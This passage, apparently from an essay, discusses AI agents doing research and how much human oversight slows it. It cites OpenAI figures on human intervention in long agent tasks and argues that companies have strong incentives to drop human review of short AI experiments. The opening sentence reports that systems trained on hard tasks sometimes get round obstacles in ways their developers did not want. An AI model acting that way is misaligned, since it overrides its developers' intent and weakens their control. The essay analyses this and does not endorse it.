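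These cases show that systems trained to finish difficult tasks sometimes get round obstacles in ways their developers did not want. They also show that companies have so far found it useful to build such systems, but not that research requires them or that the systems have goals that last beyond a task. The longest of the research projects described here took an agent about six days, and nobody has yet watched an AI system run a research programme for years.

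OpenAI's figures on human help can be read either way. In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, so people were still doing much of the steering. But the share of such tasks that agents finished alone nearly tripled between March and October. If that continues, people will steer less because there is less need for it, whether or not research could have continued with them in charge.

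Keeping people in charge slows research proportionally more when experiments are short. If a committee needs a week to approve each year-long drug trial, removing the committee saves less than 2% of the time. If a software experiment takes an hour and a person takes a day to look at the result, removing the person makes the cycle 25 times faster. Drexler's arrangement would therefore slow medicine only a little but slow AI research a great deal, and companies in AI research compete on speed and have the strongest reason to let the agents decide what to try next.
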